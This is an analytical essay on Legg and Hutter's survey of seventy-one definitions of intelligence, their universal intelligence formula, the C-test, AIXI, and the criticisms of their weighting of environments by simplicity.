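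Translation may explain some of the difference in these studies. *Ngware* may simply be the Zimbabwean word for prudence, which psychologists have mistranslated as "intelligence." But the difference also appears within a single language. Americans who described an intelligent person in their own terms named practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence, and conventional tests mostly ignore social competence. Conceptions from other cultures also partly overlap with those of psychologists. When researchers analyzed what people in Taiwan meant by intelligence, they found five components, one of which looked much like g. The others included understanding other people, understanding oneself, and knowing when to assert one's intellect and when to hide it.

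Such differences can affect children. In San José, California, teachers and Anglo and Asian parents put more weight on cognitive skills, while Latino parents tended to emphasize social ones. The more closely a group's parents shared the teachers' conception of intelligence, the better its children did at school, without exception. Sternberg and Kaufman take this to mean that teachers reward children who grow up with the teachers' own idea of intelligence. It could also mean that parents who value cognitive skills spend more time teaching them to their children. We can't tell which explanation is right from the ranking of only a handful of groups.

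Adaptation to the environment has been prominent in psychologists' definitions since 1921, but what counts as adaptation varies from place to place. Sternberg and Kaufman describe a village in Kenya where many children have parasitic infections and frequent stomachaches. Traditional medicine there offers hundreds of herbal remedies, some of which seem to work, and people regard a child who has learned to use them as better adapted than one who hasn't. A psychologist who defines intelligence as adapting to one's environment should presumably count that knowledge in the village and ignore it in Chicago. Meumann objected that Stern's definition gives no way to weigh one kind of adaptation against another, and a higher correlation between two pencil-and-paper tests doesn't provide one.

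## The 2007 collection of seventy-one definitions

Psychologists' tests agreed better than their definitions, but Legg and Hutter thought the definitions agreed too, once one looked past the wording. Both were AI researchers at IDSIA, a laboratory near Lugano in Switzerland. Their collection consists mostly of 71 numbered quotations. Eighteen are "collective" definitions from groups and reference books, 35 come from psychologists, and 18 come from AI researchers, including one from Legg and Hutter. They claim that many of these definitions, "suitably interpreted", express a single idea.

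A lot depends on that phrase. The entries are short enough to go through them all and see how much interpretation the claim requires.

### What the entries are

The seventy-one entries represent far fewer than seventy-one theories. Sixteen of the eighteen collective entries come from dictionaries and encyclopedias. The other two are the American Psychological Association's 1996 list and the 1994 statement with fifty-two signatories. Lexicographers report how people use a word, and they also look at each other's work. Legg and Hutter knew this and tried to list the original source each time, but near-duplicates remain. The American Heritage Dictionary has "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", and the Compact Oxford has nearly the same words followed by "and skills". Wikipedia's entry, from October 2006, begins its list of abilities with reasoning, planning, solving problems and thinking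 abstractly, in the same order as the 1994 statement.

At least nine of the psychologists' entries came through one handbook that Sternberg edited in 2000, and most of these originated in the 1921 symposium. V. A. C. Henmon's entry is from a different 1921 article, but he also contributed to the symposium. So more than a quarter of the psychologists' entries come from people who answered the same question in the same journal at about the same time. L. L. Thurstone has two entries. Sternberg has one of his own and also helped write the American Psychological Association's.

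Some entries hardly define anything. Herrnstein and Murray's is just "cognitive ability", and Robert and Ada Yerkes remark that intelligence is an assemblage of functions, none of which anyone completely understands. Eight of the psychologists' entries have no reference. The collection omits Thorndike's 1921 definition, which concerns good responses from the point of view of truth or fact.

Short quotations can also leave out what people thought. Rudolf Pintner's entry is "Ability to adapt oneself adequately to relatively new situations in life." In the symposium, which Thorndike opened, his next sentence added that intelligence seems to include getting along well "in all sorts of situations". That would have helped Legg and Hutter's case, but they didn't have it. S. S. Colvin's entry leaves out his objections to other definitions. He thought a definition built around new problems was too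 narrow, because he wanted to count animals that learn only by trial and error, and that "mental adaptability to environment" was too broad, because it would count the instincts of ants and bees. Pintner's definition seems open to the first objection. Yet Colvin also wrote that his own conception was, in a sense, substantially the same as the one he called too narrow, so perhaps he would have sided with Legg and Hutter.

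### From many definitions to one sentence

At the end of the collection, Legg and Hutter list three features that they find again and again. Intelligence is a property that an individual agent has as it interacts with its environment. It is related to the agent's ability to succeed or profit with respect to some goal. And it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different objectives and environments. Putting these together gives their definition:

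"Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Learning, adapting and understanding don't appear in the definition. Legg and Hutter regard them as implicit, since an agent needs them to succeed in a wide range of environments.

One way to test the synthesis is to count only what each entry states outright. An entry may state several of the following features, or none.

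- Adaptation or learning: the entry mentions learning, adapting, adjusting, improving, acquiring knowledge or skill, or dealing with something new.
- Named mental faculties: it names a particular faculty, such as memory, reasoning, judgment or understanding. Learning has its own row, and "cognitive ability" is too general to count.
- Goals: it mentions a goal, objective, end or purpose. Solving problems is not enough.
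- Range of environments: it mentions many or varied environments, tasks or kinds of performance.
- Limited resources: it mentions limits on knowledge, time or computation. Speed alone is not enough.
- Test performance: it mentions tests.

Numbers in parentheses are doubtful cases, which are extra to the main count.

| Feature | Collective (18) | Psychologists (35) | AI researchers (18) | All (71) |
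|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation or learning | 18 | 14 (+3) | 6 (+1) | 38 (+4) |
| Named mental faculties | 13 | 11 (+4) | 0 | 24 (+4) |
| Goals | 0 (+2) | 5 (+4) | 10 (+2) | 15 (+8) |
| Range of environments | 0 (+2) | 3 (+1) | 7 (+1) | 10 (+4) |
| Limited resources | 0 | 0 (+1) | 5 (+1) | 5 (+2) |
| Test performance | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

These are the doubtful cases, with the words that cause the doubt.

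| Feature | Doubtful entries |
|---|---|
| Adaptation or learning | Henmon ("capacity for knowledge"); Wechsler ("deal effectively with the environment"); Stoddard ("adaptedness to goal"); Nakashima (criteria "acquired" along the way) |
| Named mental faculties | Das (planning); Drever (grasping relationships); Thurstone (imagined trial and error); Young (perceiving order) |
| Goals | Encyclopedia Britannica ("directed toward effective adaptation"); Wordnet and Dearborn ("profit"); Anastasi ("survival and advancement"); Simonton ("thrive"); Thurstone ("advantage"); Masum ("doing well"); Warwick ("successful life") |
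| Range of environments | The 1994 statement and the Columbia Encyclopedia ("general"); Wechsler ("global"); Goertzel ("complex environments") |
| Limited resources | Stoddard ("economy"); Albus ("uncertain environment") |

Someone else would sort a few of these entries differently, but it would take many changes to alter the overall pattern. Adaptation or learning is the only feature that most entries share, and it is one of those that Legg and Hutter left implicit in their own definition. The two features their definition does mention, goals and a wide range of environments, are much rarer. Even counting every doubtful case, 23 entries mention goals and 14 mention a range of environments.

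Only five entries clearly have both, and all five come from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter. The earlier definition closest to theirs is David Fogel's from 1995, which calls a system intelligent if it "generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments". None of the 53 entries from outside AI research clearly has both, though David Wechsler's and D. K. Simonton's arguably do.

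The AI researchers also never name a mental faculty, while most of the dictionaries do. This is probably because somebody building a machine can't assume that it has anything like judgment or imagination, and has to decide what it should achieve. A psychologist who tests schoolchildren, by contrast, can assume that a child has purposes, and wants to know what the child's mind can do.

### The choice of ten definitions

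Legg and Hutter would object to counting explicit words, because their claim was about what the definitions imply. *Universal Intelligence* gives the full argument, which begins with ten definitions of human intelligence that, in their view, take "a similar perspective". These come from Binet, Dearborn, Pintner, Colvin, Bingham, Wechsler, the American Psychological Association, Sternberg, Snow and Simonton.

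Legg and Hutter argue that each definition describes an individual dealing with something outside, such as an environment, problem or situation. Several definitions mention success or profit, and nobody can succeed without a goal. The definitions don't specify the goal, so it can vary from person to person. The definitions also stress learning and adaptation, which would be pointless if the individual knew the environment fully in advance. An intelligent individual must therefore be able to deal with a range of possibilities, which Legg and Hutter call "environments".

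The last step adds the most to the original definitions. Under the rules above, seven of the ten definitions clearly mention adaptation or learning, two clearly mention a goal (Wechsler's and Sternberg's), and only Simonton's clearly mentions a range of environments. For the rest, the range has to be inferred from the fact that learners don't know what they will meet. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish a *wide* range. A man who moves to an unfamiliar fishing village has a great deal to learn, and Colvin's definition would count him as intelligent if he learned it, even if he would be hopeless anywhere else.

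Five of the ten definitions are also connected to one psychologist, Sternberg. Three come from a book he edited, he co-wrote the fourth, and he gave the fifth in an interview.

Legg and Hutter then read several definitions that look different from their own as implicit in it. The 1994 statement lists capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly, and an agent that lacked any of these would do worse in some environments. They see intelligence as the effect of such capacities, which other kinds of agent might achieve through capacities that humans don't have. Anne Anastasi defined intelligence as the abilities required for survival and advancement "within a particular culture". They reply that culture is part of the environment, although "a particular culture" sounds more like the opposite of a wide range of environments.

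Legg and Hutter set other definitions aside. They argue that Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. For Henmon's "capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", they question whether a library has knowledge and, if so, whether it is intelligent. They require an agent to be able to use what it knows.

These are fair complaints about Terman and Henmon. Legg and Hutter also use terms that need defining, "goal" and "environment", but they go on to define both mathematically.

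Treating the abilities named in other definitions as implicit in this one is more of a problem, because the same could be done with almost any ability. Memory, patience and a good sense of smell all help an agent achieve goals in some environments. If every useful ability counts as support for the definition, finding another one in someone's list isn't much evidence for it.

Some entries conflict with Legg and Hutter's definition, however. Cyril Burt wrote that in measuring intelligence "we try to rule out the effects of the child's zeal, interest, industry". A child who works hard achieves more goals than an equally clever child who doesn't, so Legg and Hutter's definition seems to credit the harder worker with more intelligence. They say that intelligence an agent has no desire to use would be unobservable and of no practical consequence, but that is what Burt was trying to measure. George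 Stoddard's definition requires activities to have "social value", whereas Legg and Hutter allow any goal.

### Synthesis or foregone conclusion

There is a good case that all of this was legitimate. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to machines, so they couldn't use a list of human faculties. They called their sentence an informal working definition, and wrote in the collection that there is hardly an objective sense in which one definition is the correct one, though some are more concise, precise and general than others. This is close to Carnap's explication, which doesn't require averaging existing usage, just as zoologists didn't decide whether whales are fish by surveying how people used the word.

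Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's standards to six families of definitions. He places Legg and Hutter's definition in the family that defines intelligence by adaptation to an environment, which he says is among the most commonly accepted by experts. He praises this approach for its simplicity but thinks it is much too broad, since bacteria adapt, tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, and some viruses infect several species. Legg and Hutter had themselves remarked that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring. Their definition doesn't commit them to that measure, because it leaves the goals open.

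The dates are the first reason to think the result was built into the choice. Legg and Hutter (2006) had already published the same sentence, word for word, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* in April 2006, more than a year before the date on the collection. There they derived it from six definitions, including the 1994 statement. In 2007 they moved that statement to the group that needed explaining and added five other definitions to the remaining five, but the sentence stayed the same. That could mean that the idea is robust, or that the sentence never depended much on which definitions they used.

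When Legg and Hutter read the psychologists, they already had a mathematical theory about agents that earn rewards in unknown environments. They say in *Universal Intelligence* that the work began with AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described some years earlier, and that their measure derives from an ordering of agents in which AIXI comes first. In the 2006 paper, they say one advantage of their informal definition is that it "can be successfully formalised".

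This limits what the collection is evidence for, but it doesn't make Legg and Hutter's definition a bad one. They had been collecting definitions for years and expected some researchers to object. The entries support fairly wide agreement that intelligence involves learning or adapting. They don't show that psychologists, AI researchers and dictionaries were all converging on the achievement of goals in many environments. That idea came mostly from AI, and Legg and Hutter stated it more cleanly than anyone before them.

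### What people have done with the sentence

Readers have often credited the collection with more than this. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, reported that Legg and Hutter "found that definitions of intelligence converge" toward their sentence. MIRI based its own working definition on the sentence, adding that an agent is more intelligent if it needs fewer resources for the same result. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) likewise said that Legg and Hutter had "distilled" the sentence from their broad review. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* drew a different lesson from the seventy-one definitions. It advises two people who notice that they mean different things by "intelligence" to stop using the word and talk about, say, problem-solving ability.

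The sentence is still in use. *What is AI, what is it not* (2025), an introduction for physicists, quotes it as an informal working definition, along with the common complaint that a system can appear intelligent without understanding anything. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the effort to relate intelligence to how well an agent makes decisions in a wide range of environments, which is how some statisticians and economists already evaluate decisions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes universal intelligence as part of an influential research tradition that is powerful for building theory but leaves aside governance and the conditions in which a real system would have to work.

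Alignment writers don't all accept it either. MIRI liked the sentence because it defines intelligence by performance that people can observe from outside. The forum comment *Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals* calls this a good way to start when people were more reluctant to talk about superintelligence, but now favors defining intelligence by cognitive processes such as planning and abstraction. Such a definition would bring back something like the faculties in Terman's definition and the 1994 statement.

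*The Start Button Problem* (2025) lists Legg and Hutter's sentence with later definitions, including one by Korteling and colleagues about achieving "complex goals in a wide range of environments", and finds the ability to achieve a variety of goals to be a recurring claim. Korteling and colleagues' wording is very close to Legg and Hutter's, and to an earlier phrase of Ben Goertzel's, so the claim may recur partly because of borrowing.

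*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) nearly repeats Legg and Hutter's procedure. It lists their definition first among five established ones, which also include the 1994 statement and the American Psychological Association's list, and looks for properties that would make an agent intelligent under all five. It identifies four properties, which are motivation, predicting the results of actions, understanding causality and learning from experience. Motivation is close to having a goal, but the paper adds causality, which is not among Legg and Hutter's three features, and omits their wide range of environments. The paper uses its properties to argue that intelligence requires grounding, as Legg and Hutter used theirs to build a general measure for machines. It seems that people who extract the essence of a set of definitions tend to find what they need for their next step.

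Later writers also quote the collection, sometimes inaccurately. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, reproduces several entries at length but combines Jensen, Huarte and Dearborn into a single definition about learning, understanding and profiting from experience. Jensen's entry describes a general factor that runs through all types of performance. Joseph Peterson defined intelligence as a biological mechanism that brings together the effects of many stimuli and gives them a unified effect in behavior, but Bui's version refers to "a bunch of stimuli". Bui then sorts definitions into top-down and ground-up approaches and proposes new ones.

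Papers that quote Legg and Hutter often go on to make new proposals. Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects Legg and Hutter's definition as "Not Feasible" because no system with finite resources could have strong ability in all computable environments. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks instead. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) objects that the formal version of Legg and Hutter's definition supplies no concrete set of tasks with an explicit notion of difficulty, and offers such a set.

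*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) does more to connect its definition with Legg and Hutter's. It defines intelligence as the ability to generate new examples of a concept from given examples, with some way to judge how close they come. If the concept is "behavior that earns the most reward in this environment" and closeness is judged by the environment's reward signal, then intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it is one facet of intelligence under the new definition.

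## The formula for universal intelligence

Most of the seventy-one definitions are only a sentence long, but Legg and Hutter turned theirs into a formula based on the lengths of computer programs. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, and N. Minaya-Collado had already published an intelligence test in 1998 that used program length to rate the difficulty of its questions.

### The C-test

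Each question in the C-test (C for comprehension) is a series of letters that the person taking the test has to continue. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives the example a, d, g, j, which continues with m because each letter is three places after the last. A harder series is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The next letter is g, because the series alternates between two others that both start at a, one moving backwards one letter at a time and the other forwards two at a time.

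Ordinary IQ tests have questions like these, but psychologists usually rate a question's difficulty by counting how many people get it wrong. Hernández-Orallo calculated it from the series itself. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the series, would have been the obvious measure, but no algorithm can compute it in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one has to know that no shorter program prints the same thing, and some of the shorter ones may run forever. He therefore used a variant by Leonid Levin that also charges for running time:

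Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p in bits + log₂ of the steps p takes), over all programs p that print x.

Doubling a program's running time raises its Kt score by as much as adding one bit to its length. This makes the search finite, because one can abandon a program as soon as its running time has pushed its score above that of the best program found so far. Kt is also related to difficulty, because somebody who knew nothing about the series and tried every program, giving more time to the shorter ones, would find the right one within roughly 2^Kt steps. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the interleaved series has a complexity of 12.

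Some series have two equally good answers. If a, b, b, c, c means "the nth letter n times", the next letter is c, but if it means "one a, then each letter twice", the next letter is d. The programs for these two patterns are about equally long, so Hernández-Orallo rejected the series. He accepted only series whose best explanation had no alternative of similar length.

*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) reports that people who took the test got fewer questions right as the calculated complexity rose. Their scores also correlated highly with their results on a conventional IQ test. That correlation isn't very surprising, since the two tests look similar, though it would have been enough for Boring to count the C-test as an intelligence test. The match between complexity and human difficulty is more impressive, because nobody had used people's mistakes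 to set the complexity ratings.

Hernández-Orallo meant to give the C-test to machines as well. But other researchers then showed that fairly simple, specialized programs could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as confirmation that the C-test measures only a part of intelligence at best.

The idea has recently come back as a way of testing language models. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, proposes a test of increasing complexity that doesn't depend on human questions or answers. Hernández-Orallo's *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) instead builds human knowledge into the measure. The "programs" in his new version are English descriptions, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", and a language model works out how complex each one is and runs it. Across twelve language models, the rank correlation between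 an item's complexity and the models' success on it was −0.79, so the models usually did worse on more complex items.

A few ambiguous questions still got through. One item numbered the words "mary had a little lamb" and then started again from "mary", but the models reasonably continued the nursery rhyme.

Legg and Hutter thought the C-test was the only formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. They called its ban on ambiguous questions "unrealistic and limiting" in 2006, but described it as an advantage a year later. Their main criticism both times was that the test is static. The series continues in the same way whatever the person answers, and they wrote that succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

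### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter therefore start with an agent and an environment. The agent sends actions, and the environment responds to each with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter use reward to give the agent its goal, because a built-in goal would limit each agent to one, and a goal explained in words would exclude every agent without language, including dogs. They borrowed the idea from animal training. A dog that always wants biscuits will learn to roll over or to fetch, depending on which earns a biscuit. Likewise, the agent always tries to collect reward, and the environment determines which actions earn it.

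One of their examples is a game played with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, because that wins half the time, while a guess of zero or two heads wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change strategy.

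Formally, an agent π is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that does the same for the next observation and reward. This definition doesn't restrict how the agent works inside, so the agent could be a program or a person pushing buttons.

It is less obvious what it means to do well in an environment. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads 936 to 900.

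Researchers usually deal with this by discounting later rewards. If each cycle of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten cycles away is worth about 0.42 now, and an agent has little reason to plan more than about twenty cycles ahead. But somebody has to choose the discount rate, and whatever they choose, some tasks will require looking further ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure of intelligence and not a different one for each rate. They solved this by allowing only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so that the value of an agent in an environment is just the total reward it can expect:

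V(π, μ) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … ≤ 1

This removes the discount rate from the formula, but it doesn't settle how much patience is worth. Some environments give rewards early and others give them late, so the value of patience now depends on how much weight each environment gets.

Legg and Hutter took "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment that a computer program can calculate and that respects the limit on total reward. If they had allowed every possible probability rule, some environments would have had no finite description, and no computer could have tested an agent in them. Environments can still involve chance, because a program only has to calculate the probability of each outcome, such as one half for each side of a coin, and doesn't have to predict the outcome itself. Some people objected that the real universe might not be computable. Legg and Hutter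 replied that no known physical law is uncomputable in this sense, and that even if one were, a computable approximation would be extremely accurate.

### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weights by considering the agent's position. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and many environments would fit what it has seen so far. The usual advice in this situation is Occam's razor, which is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

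They point out that intelligence tests already assume this. The obvious next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Someone who answers 58 has made no mathematical mistake, yet the examiner will mark the answer wrong.

Following Occam's razor can also be fatal. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player will keep saying yes, but the man shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still want to rate the first player as more intelligent, so they need a measure that rewards using Occam's razor on average across many environments.

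Kolmogorov complexity provides this. They number the computable environments and define K(μ), the complexity of an environment μ, as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints its number on a chosen reference machine. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit halves it. In their code, no valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to no more than 1.

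The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where Σ means adding up the results for every environment μ in the allowed set. This is how the formula corresponds to the informal definition.

| Informal definition | Formula |
|---|---|
| "an agent's" | π |
| "ability to achieve" | V(π, μ), the expected total reward |
| "goals" | the rewards, which are part of each environment μ |
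| "in a wide range of environments" | the sum over all computable environments with limited total reward |
| (nothing) | 2^(−K(μ)), the weight for simplicity |

The weight in the last row comes from the theory of prediction, not from Binet or Wechsler, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that people don't usually mention Occam's razor when they define intelligence. A psychologist could fully accept their verbal definition and still reject the formula because of how it weights environments.

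### A toy calculation

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each. I have added a second specialist, which earns 1 in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere.

| Agent | 3 bits | 5 bits | 10 bits | Sum with the weights | Sum without weights |
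|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the most complex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.094 | 1.8 |
| Specialist in the simplest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |

The generalist scores almost a hundred times as much as the first specialist, which is what Legg and Hutter wanted. But the second specialist beats the generalist, even though it is useless in two environments out of three. The weights favor simple environments, so an agent that does well in a simple environment can score highly without being good at many things.

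The real sum has infinitely many environments, but critics have found the same problem there. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well on everything. They add that many very simple environments, such as one that always gives the same observation and reward, are useless for comparing agents.

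The total weight at each level of complexity can fall more slowly than the toy case suggests. A 21-bit environment has half the weight of a 20-bit one, but there may be almost twice as many 21-bit environments. Hernández-Orallo calculated that with some ways of writing programs, the total falls so slowly that it looks almost constant at first. It must eventually fall, because the weights have a finite sum. He therefore concluded that easy problems count for more than hard ones, whereas an examiner would normally want hard problems to count for at least as much, as they do in the C-test.

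For this reason he rejects Legg and Hutter's suggestion that their measure generalizes the C-test to environments that respond to the agent. In a letter series, the pattern that generates the series is also the solution, so a complex series is a hard one. In other environments, complexity need not match difficulty. Legg and Hutter themselves describe an enormously complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent can do perfectly there without understanding anything.

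They answer that Occam's razor applies to explanations of the environment, not to solutions to it, so the weights should depend on the environment's complexity. That seems right as advice to an agent trying to work out which environment it is in. It is a weaker argument about how to grade the agent, because a test doesn't have to weight environments by how likely the agent is to encounter them.

### From random actions to AIXI

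Legg and Hutter tested the formula on a series of imaginary agents, to see whether it ranks them sensibly.

An agent that acts at random gets a low score, though not zero, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, also scores very low. It is excellent at chess but can't do anything else, and chess has a small weight because it is a fairly complex environment.

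The next agent is a simple learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record for the current observation; otherwise it acts at random. Legg and Hutter argue that it outperforms the random agent in almost all environments, and that it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities that Deep Blue would miss.

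The simple learner has trouble with an environment that has two actions, up and down, and rewards the agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time. A reward in cycle k is 2⁻ᵏ, half as large as one in the cycle before. The learner can't discover that it should alternate because it doesn't remember its previous action, but an agent that keeps statistics on the last two cycles can.

This example has two complications. A random agent changes its action half the time, so it earns half of the available reward on average. The simple learner probably does worse, because it tends to repeat an action that has earned something, and here repeating an action earns nothing. One exception doesn't refute a claim about almost all environments, but Legg and Hutter gave only an informal argument for that claim. The shrinking rewards also leave little time for learning. An agent that takes ten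 cycles to spot the pattern has missed about 99.9 percent of the reward, so luck in the first few guesses matters more than the ability to learn.

Their other example is a playground slide. In each cycle an agent at the bottom can rest, which earns 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴, or climb, which earns nothing. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle, whatever it does, and earns 2⁻ᵏ. Over the first two cycles, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, even if it remembers the last two cycles. Legg and Hutter's next agent adds up its estimates of the next two rewards, so it climbs.

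Legg and Hutter could continue in this way with agents that remember more and look further ahead, but they say that for more complicated agents it is usually difficult to prove which of two has the higher score. They were also unsure how well humans would score. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialized for human senses, and they thought some learning programs might have comparable scores.

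Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment and weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. No computer can run it, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity.

Legg and Hutter give a short argument for why AIXI has the highest universal intelligence. They combine all the environments into a single mixture, keeping each one's weight. An agent's expected reward in the mixture equals the weighted sum of its results in the separate environments, which is its universal intelligence. Acting in the mixture is like being put in an environment drawn at random, with simple ones more likely, without being told which one it is. AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes expected reward in that situation.

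AIXI's first place therefore isn't independent evidence that the formula measures intelligence. But AIXI seems to deserve a high rank for other reasons, and that is better evidence. Legg and Hutter cite proofs that it eventually performs optimally in every environment where a general agent can, including many standard problems in prediction, classification and gambling. The ranking of the simple agents is also evidence, because it mostly agrees with common sense and nobody designed the formula around those agents.

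### The replies of 2007

Legg and Hutter presented the idea at several conferences before publishing the full paper. The most common objection was that the definition was obviously wrong, though nobody who said so could explain why. One of the two men chased such a critic out of the conference center and down the street, begging for an explanation. The second most common objection was that the definition was obviously right and everybody already knew it. They partly agreed, since the formula follows quite directly if one accepts describing goals as rewards and adds Occam's razor. But they answered that nobody had previously put these pieces together or argued that the result should be called intelligence.

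The philosopher Ned Block had a more specific worry about the Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges can't tell its typed conversation from a human's. He imagined a machine that passes by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. It would seem intelligent, although it only finds the right line.

Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how absurdly the machine works. If it succeeds in a huge range of environments, it has the ability they want. Their formula can't exclude the table. Very complex environments and very late rewards add almost nothing to the sum, so a large enough finite table could come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Penalizing agents for the memory or computing they use could exclude such tables, but Legg and Hutter keep efficiency out of their definition. Their reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks intelligence depends partly on how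 a system arrives at its answers. R. R. Gudwin, one of the AI researchers in their collection, thought so and wanted to examine a system's architecture as well as its behavior.

Legg and Hutter answer John Searle's Chinese room in much the same way. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside the room think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that this system understands nothing, although it behaves as if it does. Legg and Hutter say that if understanding affects performance in some well-defined situation, the formula already counts it. Otherwise, they say, it is irrelevant to building powerful machines, and they aren't sure what the word would mean. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and the soul.

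The first half of this argument works well against anyone who thinks that a machine without understanding must eventually fail at something. It doesn't answer Searle, who assumed from the start that the room performs perfectly. Searle agrees with Legg and Hutter about what the room can do, but not about whether that is what we should care about, and a measure of performance can't settle that disagreement.

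The no-free-lunch theorem looks like a stronger objection because it is mathematical. David Wolpert showed, roughly, that all methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. For example, if every continuation of a series of zeros and ones is equally likely, no method predicts the next digit better than a coin toss. Edmonds argued that universal intelligence was therefore impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply, because their formula doesn't give all environments equal weight.

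This is correct, but it shows that the formula can rank agents only because some environments count for more than others. With equal weights, the differences between agents would disappear. Legg and Hutter justify their particular weights by arguing that people regard Occam's razor as rational. That supports giving simpler environments more weight, but it doesn't justify halving the weight for each additional bit or choosing a particular reference machine to count the bits. Legg and Hutter also admit that a different theorem might limit how well computable agents can score. They note that if humans scored above that limit, this would prove that something in us is not computable.

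Others complained that a definition nobody can compute is useless. Legg and Hutter answer by comparing intelligence with randomness. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so nobody can prove by testing that it is random in Martin-Löf's sense. In practice, people run many statistical tests and accept that the tests may have missed a pattern. They don't define randomness as passing those tests. If they did, somebody could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter think researchers should likewise define intelligence as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests of it.

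This is a good argument against definitions like Boring's, and the specialized programs that did well on IQ tests are much like the regular sequence. But the comparison makes universal intelligence look better than it should in two ways. A sequence that fails even one valid test is not random, whereas an agent that fails in one environment might still have a high score overall. And Martin-Löf's definition is supported by equivalence proofs, while Legg and Hutter had only a plausible way to turn a sentence into a formula.

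Legg and Hutter were more tentative about rewards. A critic might say that rewards don't come from the universe, and certainly not with their total limited to 1. They agree that a reward is an interpretation of what is happening, like the pain of touching something hot, and that in humans the interpretation takes place inside the agent. But a perfect agent that controlled its own rewards could simply set them to the maximum, which they compare to a person taking drugs. They say the most accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that observes the environment and issues the rewards. They included the goal system in the environment because it was simpler.

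That answers the complaint about the limit on total reward, since whoever designs the goal system can impose one. But it doesn't show that reward can represent goals in general. Suppose a brilliant mathematician takes part in a test and finds the points boring, so she spends the session trying to work out how the machine generates its observations. She is achieving her own goal, but her score will be terrible. Legg and Hutter mention a related problem in animal experiments, where it can be hard to tell whether an animal was unable to solve a task or didn't learn what the task was. Their formula measures how well an agent pursues goals that somebody else has set through rewards. That is a natural thing to want from a machine, but it is narrower than "ability to achieve goals".

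### What they left open

Legg and Hutter hoped that a precise definition would attract equally precise criticism, and it did. Hernández-Orallo could accept the agents, the environments and the rewards, object to one term, 2^(−K(μ)), and work out the effect of changing it. In the toy case, anyone can check by arithmetic that removing the weights moves the generalist from second place to first. When Terman and Thorndike disagreed about intelligence, neither could point to exactly where the other had gone wrong.

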